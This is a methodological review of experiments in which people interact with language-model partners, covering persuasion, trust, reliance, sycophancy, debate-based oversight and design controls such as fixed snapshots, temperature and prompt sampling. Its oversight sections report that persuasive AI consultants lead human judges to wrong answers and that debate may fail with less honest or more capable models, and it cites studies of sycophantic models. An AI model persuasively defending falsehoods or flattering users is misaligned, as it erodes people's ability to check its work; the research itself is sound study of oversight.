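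A meta-analysis can combine such comparisons, but it cannot easily show which feature of a study affected the result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and humans were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The researchers attributed 76% of the variation among the estimates to real differences between studies and the rest to chance.

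The model alone did not significantly explain those differences. A combination of model, topic and conversation format explained 82% of them, but the analysis estimated six coefficients from only 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, a sign that it may have fitted noise, as Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the studies tested one model on one kind of task, so the effects of model and task would be hard to separate even in a larger collection. The average also leaves out the newer models that beat human experts, because the search ended in May 2025.

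Even the record of which models researchers used can be wrong. Hölbling and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both experiments by Chen and colleagues, although the first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The error didn't affect their results, because they grouped all Claude models together, but it would matter in a comparison of versions.

### Why do the chatbots persuade?

Most of these researchers think that chatbots persuade by supplying information. In the conspiracy experiments, the prompt that banned evidence was the only one that clearly weakened the effect. Costello and colleagues (2026) also rated the model's first message in each conversation and found that belief fell further when the message contained more factual rebuttal, but not when it did more to build rapport. The first message is a sensible choice because the participant's replies can influence the model's later messages.

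In the 2025 British experiments, too, prompts that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. In the 2026 British study, the limits on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, so participants may have been responding to the amount of information whether or not it was true.

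The American results do not fit this account. Chen, Kalla and Le rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and found that using sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people changed their minds. The strongest association was with calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, which GPT-5 used unusually often with the plain prompt. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that these associations may not be causal. For example, a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person has already begun to agree. The randomised comparison of prompts is stronger evidence, and it also showed no general benefit from information.

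They also raise the possibility that forbidding facts in a prompt might make the model worse at arguing in general, in which case the missing evidence would not explain all of the lost persuasion. Costello and colleagues accept the related point that their prompt removed specific facts, citations and precise claims together. The experiment therefore shows that the combination matters, but not which part of it people responded to.

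The two research programmes also found different effects of message length, but they tested quite different limits. Costello and colleagues halved the length of the model's replies without a detectable loss of persuasion, while the 2026 British study found a large loss from shorter, slower messages. The "short" conversations about conspiracy theories still contained 588 words and about 18 claims from the model, more than the restricted British chatbot produced. Both results are compatible with the idea that more information increases persuasion up to a point.

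Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar results. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief had 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, and Costello and colleagues concluded that dialogue was unnecessary for a large effect. The 2025 British experiments found dialogue 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) concluded that conversation is substantially more persuasive. By their figures, a single message had about 66% to 71% of the effect of a dialogue, within the margin of error of the 79%.

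The explanation may change again when experiments measure actions rather than attitudes. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, earlier work found that information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action than at changing attitudes. For their fundraising experiment, they therefore chose a narrower kind of information, about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. The AI raised more than professional canvassers, but every AI conversation used Claude Opus 4.6 with that one strategy, so the experiment cannot show whether another model or appeal would have raised as much.

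## How much do they matter in experiments on trust and on human oversight of AI?

Persuasion experiments mostly measure changes in what people believe or support. Experiments on trust measure several outcomes, such as whether participants say they trust a partner, act on its advice, or risk something on its good behaviour in a game. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Cooperation in a game is also a choice, but a different one from reliance.

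A change in the partner or its presentation can affect one measure without affecting another. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who had seen warnings about the risks of asking chatbots for health information rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 among those who had not. Yet the two groups were about equally confident that they could decide when to use a chatbot (3.85 and 3.97).

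### Stated trust and feelings of closeness

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people trust a chatbot less when it is less agreeable. They made four chatbots from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three had system prompts telling them to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no such prompt. Two hundred people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four chatbots.

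Participants rated their trust in the accuracy-first chatbot at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the model with no special prompt. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). They also found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But participants who used it changed their opinions in 36% of discussions, compared with 36% to 39% in the other groups.

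The prompts changed agreement and tone together, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, so participants may have disliked the blunt wording rather than the disagreement. The comparison condition was also not fully neutral, because GPT-5.4-mini with no special prompt already took the user's side in 72% to 80% of answers on three standard tests. Neither agreeable prompt raised its ratings further. That default comes from the company's training, and a model with a blunter default could make the accuracy-first prompt look harmless and the agreeable prompts look effective.

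The same instruction can have different effects on different models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models personas that varied in agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. One model was completely sycophantic with every persona, and another showed a moderate relationship in the opposite direction. Many of these models were small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

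In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that resembles them. They ran three experiments over 20 months, each with the model that was current at the time. Each participant chatted with two versions of a chatbot, knowing that both were AI, and then rated statements such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I enjoyed our conversation".

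| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | August 2024 | June 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4, latest version at the time | GPT-4.1 |
| Two versions | Anxious or not anxious | Extroverted or introverted | Participant's own personality or its opposite |
| Participants analysed | 89 | 97 | 100 |
| What the model could read | Last eight turns | Last eight turns | Whole conversation |
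| Personality questionnaire | After the chats | After the chats | Before the chats |
| Main result | More anxious people felt closer to the anxious version (correlation 0.30) | More extroverted people felt closer to the extroverted version (correlation 0.28) | People felt closer to the version with their own personality (0.57 standard deviations) |

In each experiment, both versions of the chatbot ran on the same model, so a change of model cannot explain why people preferred one version to the other. But the model changed between experiments, which makes them hard to compare. In Experiment 1, participants wrote more negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one. In Experiment 2, the chatbot's personality made no significant difference to the tone of participants' messages. Castiello and colleagues suggest that signs of distress invite empathy and that introversion does not.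 That is plausible, but the later GPT-4 may also have portrayed the personalities differently. The researchers changed the trait and the model at the same time, so their data fit either explanation.

Before Experiment 3, the researchers switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 and made other changes, including using a different recruitment platform. They had limited GPT-4's memory of the conversation to keep it from drifting towards the participant's style, but they dropped the limit because GPT-4.1 followed instructions better in pilot tests. Changing the model can therefore change a study's design as well as the replies.

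Experiment 3, the only preregistered one, shows the clearest effect, but similarity may not fully explain it. The chatbot that matched the participant's personality wrote more positive messages than the one with the opposite personality, and agreeable and extroverted participants preferred it more strongly than others did. For an agreeable person, the opposite chatbot is disagreeable, so some participants may have preferred the matching chatbot because it was more pleasant.

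### Reliance on advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by whether people adopted an assistant's answer. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The system prompt told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer.

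Students adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation 95% of the time if the model had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. The students in the last group knew that the model was unreliable. Just after most of them had followed it, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the first group.

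The feedback after each conversation made a large difference. In the paper's main comparison, people who received feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. These figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because later experiments ended with a question that participants felt sure about.

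This design fixes whether the model's answer is right, the part of its behaviour that matters most for reliance, and leaves the wording free. The control was imperfect because the model struggled to defend some wrong answers coherently. The results also depend on how well the model argues. In the fourth experiment, participants followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human one 65% of the time, and a weaker model might have narrowed or reversed that gap. OpenAI has since deprecated GPT-4.5, the model used in the first experiment.

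### Cooperation in a game

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns three points, and if both defect, each earns one. If only one defects, the defector earns five points and the other player earns none. Each participant played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, whom the researchers introduced as a human, a rule-based AI and a large language model. All three were the same snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

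Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7% with the language model. They also took 14% to 21% longer to decide when they believed the opponent was human. The differences in cooperation are weak evidence, because each of the two gaps between human and AI has a p-value of about 0.03 and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the three comparisons. Men cooperated least with the rule-based AI, while women cooperated more with it than with the language model, but with 15 people of each sex, this pattern could easily change in another sample.

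Participants' opinions of the opponents did not match how they had played. They had cooperated with both AIs at almost the same rate, and both were the same model, but when asked to choose between the two, 60% called the rule-based one more reliable.

The opponent could play differently under different labels even though the experiment used one snapshot, because the model received the participant's choice after each round and could adapt. If people begin more generously against a supposed human, the model may respond generously and encourage more of the same, so a small initial difference could grow over 50 rounds. The gap of about six points would still be a fair estimate of the label's total effect with this model, but the same beliefs might produce a different gap with a less forgiving one. Experimenters who knew the label also relayed the choices between rooms, so the experiment retained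 one of the older sources of expectancy effects.

### Debates with human judges

Oversight here means people judging, checking or correcting what an AI produces. This becomes difficult when the AI knows more than they do. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false answer is hard to defend against an equally able opponent. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time.

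*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could quote from the full text, which the 21 human judges did not have, and software marked each quotation that matched it. For each argument, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidates and another model picked the most persuasive. The researchers tuned their prompts to win debates rather than to help judges find the truth, so they did not select prompts for the result they hoped to see.

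In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which judges already had opinions. The 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the pandemic, assessed factual claims about it and could question the GPT-4o debaters during three live rounds.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on claims about scientific and technological developments. The study had 507 participants across five versions of the experiment. The table shows the two versions that can be compared directly, with group sizes calculated from the published percentages.

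| Subject | Debater | Human judges | Accuracy without AI | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | 21 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 (2025) | GPT-4o | 68 | 61% before consultancy, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 for consultancy, 92 for debate | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

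Debate did better than consultancy all three times, with a different model and subject each time, which is some reassurance that the finding does not depend on one implementation. But the evidence is uneven. In the COVID-19 study, the advantage was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate and none after consultancy, but that alone doesn't show that the two methods differ. Their debate group happened to start ten points lower, and chance could easily explain the final gap between 58% and 49% in groups of this size.

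Across three studies, judges' accuracy after debate fell from 88% to 70% to 58% as the debaters became more capable. The drop can't be attributed to the models, because almost everything else changed too. Khan and colleagues trained their judges for weeks and kept the best 21 of 30, and the verified quotations gave judges firm evidence. The judges in the later studies were online participants without that training. Each team's main comparisons used one debater model with one set of instructions for each role, so no single study can show how much the model mattered to human judges.

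The debates also depend on how well a model argues for something false. Developers train models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues note that such models tend to argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. A judge who picks the better argument will then often be right, but this advantage might disappear with a less honest model. Carro and colleagues feared that both sides would drift towards the same position, so they instructed their debaters to keep to a consistent one.

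### Reviewing work with AI help

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT helps people find flaws in software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do. The 34 participants, all computer engineering students, inspected two lists of about 40 requirements each, one for the video game Arkanoid and one for Snake. They looked for nine kinds of flaw, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. Half used ChatGPT for the first list and worked alone on the second, and the other half did the reverse.

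Students scored about 8% lower with ChatGPT on a measure that combines the share of flaws they found with the share of their reported flaws that were real. The uncertainty intervals for the two conditions overlapped, so the size of the drop is unclear. ChatGPT did not significantly change how long the inspection took or how well students judged which flaws were harmful. Broccia and colleagues suggest that some students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT and read less carefully.

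ChatGPT was a tool in this study, not a confederate, because the researchers gave it no instructions and the students wrote their own prompts. But the study has the same problem of uncontrolled implementations. In May 2025, when the experiment took place, students used models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, depending on their subscription and remaining quota. The model could therefore differ between students, and perhaps even within one inspection. Students who pay for ChatGPT may also have more practice with it, so researchers could not establish which model family helped more from a simple comparison of the two.

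Broccia and colleagues also report that students who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7% between sessions, compared with 12% for the others, and conclude that early help from AI may slow learning. The design cannot establish this, because two groups and two sessions give only four average scores. An overall level, a difference between sessions, a difference between groups and an effect of ChatGPT can account for all four. If one group also learned more slowly, the scores alone could not separate that from the effect of ChatGPT. Everyone inspected Arkanoid first, so some of the apparent learning may also be due to the Snake list being easier.

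People working with a model can also be less accurate than the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports this from an experiment where people questioned a language model before choosing an answer. Participants were at least somewhat selective, and moved towards the model's initial answer less often when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the model sometimes argued for the correct answer in conversation after initially giving the wrong one. The AI's accuracy could therefore vary between conversations.

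### Why oversight is the harder case

Trust researchers usually want to vary one trait of the partner, such as its warmth, while keeping its competence the same. In a study of oversight, competence is part of the treatment, because whether people catch an AI's errors depends on how many it makes, how visible they are and how well the AI defends them.

Suppose people working alone are right 70% of the time. With an assistant, they accept its answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls to 62% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7). If the assistant is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises to 86%. People behave the same way in both cases, but researchers would conclude that AI help is harmful in the first and useful in the second. In the second case, people would also do worse than the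 assistant alone, as in *Confirmation bias*.

The students who inspected requirements may have been closer to the first case, and if so, a stronger model could turn their loss into a gain. This would not make them better at oversight, because if they still accepted four answers in five regardless of quality, they would miss most of the model's errors. Studies of oversight therefore need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, since overall accuracy largely reflects the model's accuracy.

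A stronger model may also make errors that are harder to notice. The best direct evidence comes from experiments with language models as judges, where researchers can try many combinations. Khan and colleagues made their debaters and consultants more persuasive, for example by generating more candidate arguments and keeping the best. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The added persuasiveness helped correct answers more in debates but wrong answers more in consultancy. An experiment with a weak consultant could therefore make consultancy look safer than it would be with a strong one.

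Other experiments with model judges found different patterns. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable debaters made little difference to the outcome on a test of truthfulness, but more capable judges did better. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant.

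These results are a poor guide to human judges. The model judges already knew most of the answers to Carro and colleagues' questions, so they had little to learn from debate, whereas human judges knew far less. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. If so, a method that works with today's models could stop working with later ones, and a successful experiment would not show how much further the gap can grow before the method fails. Future systems may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning, knowledge and persuasive skill at once, while the 2024 experiment gave its debaters an advantage only in information.

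### Live conversations and stored outputs

Showing every participant the same stored outputs makes the AI's errors identical and removes variation between conversations, but the experiment then tests whether people notice those particular errors. Participants also can't question a doubtful claim and see how the AI responds, which is often how people decide whether to believe it.

Live models have the opposite problem, because good ones make few errors. If 100 people each check ten answers, they will see about 50 errors in total from a model that is wrong 5% of the time. From a model that is wrong 1% of the time, they will see about ten, which is too few to estimate reliably how often people catch errors. Researchers can add errors, but people who see one in every second answer may become more watchful than those who see one in every hundred.

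Jones and colleagues and the debate researchers took a middle course by assigning the answer that the model had to defend and letting it write its own arguments. This gives plenty of errors and spreads them evenly over the questions. But defending a false answer on instruction differs from making a mistake without instruction. Uninstructed mistakes may cluster on questions that people also find hard, where people are least likely to catch them. A model may also argue differently when the prompt looks like a test than it does in ordinary use.

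The effect of live interaction seems to depend on what it replaces. Khan and colleagues found that judges were as accurate when they read finished debates as when they could question the debaters after each round. The finished debates already contained both sides' arguments and replies, so the judges' own questions may have added little. Jones and colleagues found live conversations much more persuasive than a fixed hint that gave the assistant's answer but no argument for it.

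A study that uses stored outputs in one condition and live ones in another changes both the condition and whether participants interact with the model. Carro and colleagues had judges read stored debates but chat live with the consultant, so their comparison of debate and consultancy also compares reading with chatting. Khan and colleagues tested both methods in stored and live form, and debate did significantly better than consultancy in each.

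Experimenters who use stored outputs can still show different texts to different participants. Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates on 100 topics, reversing the order of the speakers in half of them. Spreading judges over many debates makes the result depend less on a few unusually good or bad arguments, though every debate still came from Claude Opus 4.5.

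## Which controls reduce the problem, and what does each cost?

Researchers can keep the language-model partner as constant as possible or average over many partners. A fixed partner makes a study easier to repeat and check, but the result applies only to that partner. Averaging supports a broader claim but takes more preparation. A study can do both by fixing several partners and assigning different ones to different participants. In every case, researchers still have to check that the partner followed its instructions and that the two conditions differ only as intended.

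### Fixing the partner

The easiest control is to request a dated snapshot instead of a product name. This takes one line of code and usually stops an update from changing the partner halfway through a study. Some fixed versions have no date in their names, so researchers also need to check the provider's documentation. For example, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, "claude-opus-5" always refers to the same model.

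The drawback of using a fixed snapshot is that the company eventually withdraws it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, the model used in the quarrel experiment and the career-reflection trial, on 14 January 2027. It will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, only 16 months later, which leaves little time to run a study, publish it and have another laboratory repeat it. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced GPT-4o's shutdown three months ahead.

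A laboratory can keep the same model and software indefinitely by running an open-weights model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, on its own machines. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) recommends this arrangement for sensitive topics because participants' messages stay in-house. But the laboratory needs suitable processors and someone to maintain them, and it can't study models whose parameters are secret. Renting an open-weights model from a hosting company is easier, but the company then controls the software and hardware.

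Deterministic serving removes the rounding differences that can change a reply even at temperature zero. The methods are becoming more efficient. *LLM-42* reports that the earlier method slowed all 11 requests when only one needed a deterministic reply, cutting the server's total output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) produced 15% to 324% more output than that method by controlling how the server groups requests. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size of the group and works with standard software, but it wastes computing power when few people are using the server. These losses hardly matter to a laboratory with a few hundred participants, though they do matter to a company with millions of users.

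Reliability is a bigger concern for a laboratory. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found that token scores could still differ when the server processed the same request in another way. A small difference often leaves the words unchanged, but a researcher who needs identical replies should test for them. Even perfect determinism, like a fixed seed, mainly helps researchers check transcripts afterwards.

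Stored replies are the only way to show everyone the same words, but they prevent any real exchange. They work well as a comparison condition. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some participants discussed a personal dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read one fixed text in the same window under the same "AI assistant" label. The researchers made the fixed text by merging the three models' restatements of the dilemma. Comparing the groups therefore separates the effect of conversing from the effect of reading something by an AI.

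### Why temperature zero is not a neutral choice

Many researchers set the temperature to zero, hoping to standardize the partner. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gendered behaviour in chatbots, did so to reduce random variation and improve control. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by voice, kept the default temperature of 1.0.

Suppose a model opens each conversation with either a question, which raises trust by 0.20 standard deviations, or advice, which has no effect. At a temperature of 1, the model asks a question 55% of the time, so the average effect is 0.11. At a temperature of 0, it always uses the more likely opening, so every participant gets the question and the effect is 0.20. If another laboratory rewords the system prompt slightly and the probability of a question falls to 45%, the effect at a temperature of 1 drops only to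 0.09, but at a temperature of 0 it disappears because every participant now gets advice.

Temperature zero therefore turns harmless variation between conversations into variation between implementations, which a larger sample cannot average out. The result is also not typical of the model, since 45% of its ordinary conversations would have opened with advice. Temperature zero is useful for checking software or regenerating a transcript, but in a live experiment the temperature people normally encounter is usually better.

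Researchers can no longer set the temperature on some recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, though GPT-6 Luna and some others can run without reasoning. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. A likely reason for these limits is that companies train and test reasoning models at one temperature, and a different one could disrupt the long intermediate text that precedes each answer. These models still choose words partly by chance, but researchers can't adjust how much.

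### Scripting only the critical points

Kuhlen and Brennan advised experimenters to script a human confederate's critical lines and leave the rest free. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of how closely a language model can follow a script. Fifteen people with degrees in health or clinical psychology wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue to encourage physical activity. Forty-three participants then tried four chatbots. One recited the script, and another was GPT-4o given only a topic and its definition. The other two were GPT-4o guided by the script, one through fine-tuning (extra training on the dialogues) and the other through prompts that listed the permitted next steps at each turn.

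| Chatbot | Scripted questions it asked | Empathy rating (1 to 5) | Rating as a motivational interview (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 99% | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| Free GPT-4o | 13% | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the script | 70% | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o prompted with the script | 96% | 3.07 | 3.74 |

The prompted version kept almost all the scripted questions and got the highest ratings. The free version was never given the questions, so its 13% isn't a failure to follow instructions. Fine-tuning worked less well and is now hard to repeat. OpenAI has closed it to new customers, will stop all new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, and will retire fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o along with the original.

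Writing a complete script is a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues then tried a partial one. Experts supplied the topics, the questions and some optional advice. At each turn, one model selected the type of reply (a question, advice or a reflection of what the person had said), and a second model generated it. The second model paraphrased the experts' questions and advice but generated the reflections freely. Sun and colleagues report that this version was about as effective as the fully scripted one, with less than 40% of the expert content. But only 21 people took part, split between the two versions, so the study could have missed a considerable difference.

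The software can insert the one sentence that matters word for word and let the model write the rest. Researchers who need a trait to change partway through can also try the prompting technique in *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to control a model's replies turn by turn. It did better than plain instructions or ordinary examples on the conversational task tested in the paper. However, the more a script dictates, the more often the partner's replies will fail to address something the participant has just said.

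### Sampling the partner

Researchers sample the partner by writing several versions of each condition's system prompt, choosing several models, and randomly assigning each participant to one combination. The prompts should come in pairs that are identical except for the sentences that define the treatment, so that any oddity in the shared text affects both conditions equally. Prompts by the same author tend to be similar, so it helps to have several people outside the team each write a pair from a written definition of the treatment.

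*Deflecting the Value Compass* gave three models the same instructions, so it sampled models but not prompts. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) sent several models messages from real group conversations and found that the replies differed in meaning from model to model, whether or not the models were given the earlier conversation.

The analysis has to let the treatment's effect differ between prompt pairs, which in a mixed-effects model requires a random slope for condition. A common shortcut is to include only a random intercept, which lets some pairs produce more trust than others across both conditions. This leaves out the variation in the treatment's effect and makes the result look too certain.

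The number of prompts a study needs depends on how much their effects vary. The table uses the earlier illustration, in which 1,000 people chat, 1,000 do not, and the effects of different implementations have a standard deviation of 0.10. The last column assumes the researcher can measure each implementation's effect perfectly, so a real study would do worse.

| Implementations | 95% confidence interval around an average effect of 0.20 | True standard deviations compatible with an estimate of 0.10 |
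|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.03 to 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.15 |

Three implementations give little information about the spread. Two may happen to be alike, or one may be unusual, and the researcher cannot tell which. With only two implementations, the upper limit in the last column would be above 3, which is useless. Ten is a reasonable target, and going from ten to twenty improves the estimate less than going from three to ten.

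Few laboratories can run ten models, although writing ten prompts is easy. A study with two or three models should report the effect for each one separately and avoid claims about models in general. Even a second model is useful, because a result that appears with only one of the two is a clear warning that the effect may depend on the model.

Sampling prompts has drawbacks besides the work of writing them. Every prompt needs its own checks, and a prompt that performs badly weakens the treatment for everyone assigned to it. Each combination also gets fewer participants, so researchers can learn little about any single prompt. A company testing one finished chatbot doesn't need to sample.

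### Checking the partner

Researchers can first test the language-model partner without participants by having a second model play people who are friendly, terse, hostile or determined to change the subject. They can run hundreds of these conversations overnight. The simulations catch refusals, broken formatting and forgotten instructions, but they can miss how a partner handles real resistance, as they did with Fang and colleagues' pushy wizard.

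Researchers therefore have to follow up with a small human pilot, and they can reuse its messages to compare candidate models. They can take a real conversation up to some point, give each model the same history and next message, and count how often the reply contains the intended behaviour. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used this kind of replay to test how several models responded to reworded versions of participants' messages. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead fed three models complete scripts of the user's side, one turn at a time. This shows how a model behaves over a whole conversation, but the scripted user never reacts to the model, so later messages may not fit its replies.

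Researchers also need to check the transcripts of the main study, because participants' ratings are a poor substitute. In Sun and colleagues' study, people gave the fixed script and the free GPT-4o the same average rating as motivational interviews, although the former asked 99% of the scripted questions and the latter 13%. This was partly because the questionnaire included items such as whether the chatbot made people feel hopeful about changing.

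Ideally the raters don't know which condition a transcript came from, but a warm partner is easy to recognise. Researchers can reduce the effect of raters' expectations by removing the condition labels, shuffling the transcripts and asking about specific acts. "Did the reply mention the participant's feeling?" leaves less room for expectation than "How warm was the partner?" The raters should also score features that should match across conditions, such as the quality of the advice. Otherwise researchers can confirm that the warm partner was warm but miss that it was also better informed.

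Before the main study, researchers can preregister a fidelity threshold, which is the minimum difference in the partner's behaviour between conditions. Abdurahman and colleagues treat preregistration as optional in research with language models, but here it stops researchers from deciding after seeing the results that fidelity was good enough. It is better to base the threshold on statistical power than on a round number. If the behaviour appears in 90% of treatment conversations and 10% of control conversations, the difference is 80 percentage points. Other things being equal, the effect shrinks to 80% of its full size, and the study needs 56% more participants for the same power (1 ÷ 0.8²). A researcher who cannot recruit that many has to improve the prompt first.

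A partner that misses the threshold in the pilot needs a new prompt and a new pilot. If it misses the threshold in the main study, the researcher should report the failure and keep every participant in the analysis, because removing the bad transcripts can bias the comparison. A small pilot can also miss problems. If none of 60 conversations fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

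Canary prompts are fixed test messages that software sends to the partner every day, using the study's own prompts and settings, to detect changes during data collection. Replies vary by chance, so comparing their exact text would raise constant false alarms. Researchers can compare averages instead. Suppose they send 20 messages five times a day, and the replies average 80 words with a standard deviation of 25. If they test reply length and two other features daily for a month, they will run 90 tests and can expect four or five false alarms at the usual 5% level. With a suitably stricter cut-off, the length test would still reliably detect a change of about 11 words within a day. Canary prompts cost almost nothing to run, but they cannot detect a change in behaviour that the test messages don't bring out.

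### Protecting the comparison

The remaining controls keep the conditions alike in everything except the treatment. The most important is to run the conditions at the same time, with the software assigning each new participant at random and in fixed proportions. A model update then affects both conditions equally. This makes the experiment less flexible, because a researcher who adds a third condition later has to recruit new participants for the first two as well.

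Researchers can match reply length by giving the same target in both prompts, such as 40 to 60 words. *The AI's Poker Face* told its model to keep every reply within 125 tokens, which prevents very long replies but does not make the average lengths equal. A hard limit in the software can cut a reply off mid-sentence. On Claude Opus 5, this limit includes the model's hidden reasoning, so a reply might end early even though the visible text is short. Anthropic advises developers to ask for the length they want in the prompt.

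Longer replies also take longer to appear. Simple Chat, the chat interface that Bermudez Schettino and colleagues built, displays text at 20 milliseconds per character, so 50 extra words add about six seconds. Researchers can turn this animation off and hold every reply until a set time after the participant's message. In their speed test, replies usually arrived within about three seconds, but with some combinations of model and device, the slowest 5% took 17 seconds or more. A set delay long enough to cover those slow replies would annoy participants, so it may be better to choose a faster model and accept a few late replies.

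Freezing the prompts before data collection prevents researchers from improving one condition more than the other as results come in. They can freeze the prompts by depositing a dated copy of the exact text in a public archive. They should also keep their own copy, since OpenAI planned to close its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026. If a frozen prompt turns out to be harmful, they will have to stop the study and start again with a new one.

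Researchers can keep the hypothesis out of the prompts by removing every word that refers to the outcome, then asking a colleague to read both versions and guess what the study is about. A neutral condition name such as "group 7" is also safer than "warm", because Simple Chat includes the condition label in the chat's web address, where participants could find it.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) kept its prompt to a minimum to measure how persuasive models are by default. Participants in the treatment group talked about policy with a model whose only instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. The control group's model had to stay on travel so that nobody could steer it back to policy. A minimal prompt leaves little room for the researcher's expectations to shape the partner's behaviour. But it leaves that behaviour almost entirely to the company that made the model, so the result is likely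 to depend more on the model version.

### What the chat platforms control and record

Several tools handle the technical side of these experiments. Some were built for oTree, a program that experimental economists often use, while others work inside Qualtrics or run on their own.

| Tool | Where it runs | Models | What it records | What researchers can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Chat | Any survey platform that can display a web page inside another | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-weights models | Messages with times, system prompt, participant and condition codes, tokens used | Model, prompt, who speaks first, limits on turns and tokens |
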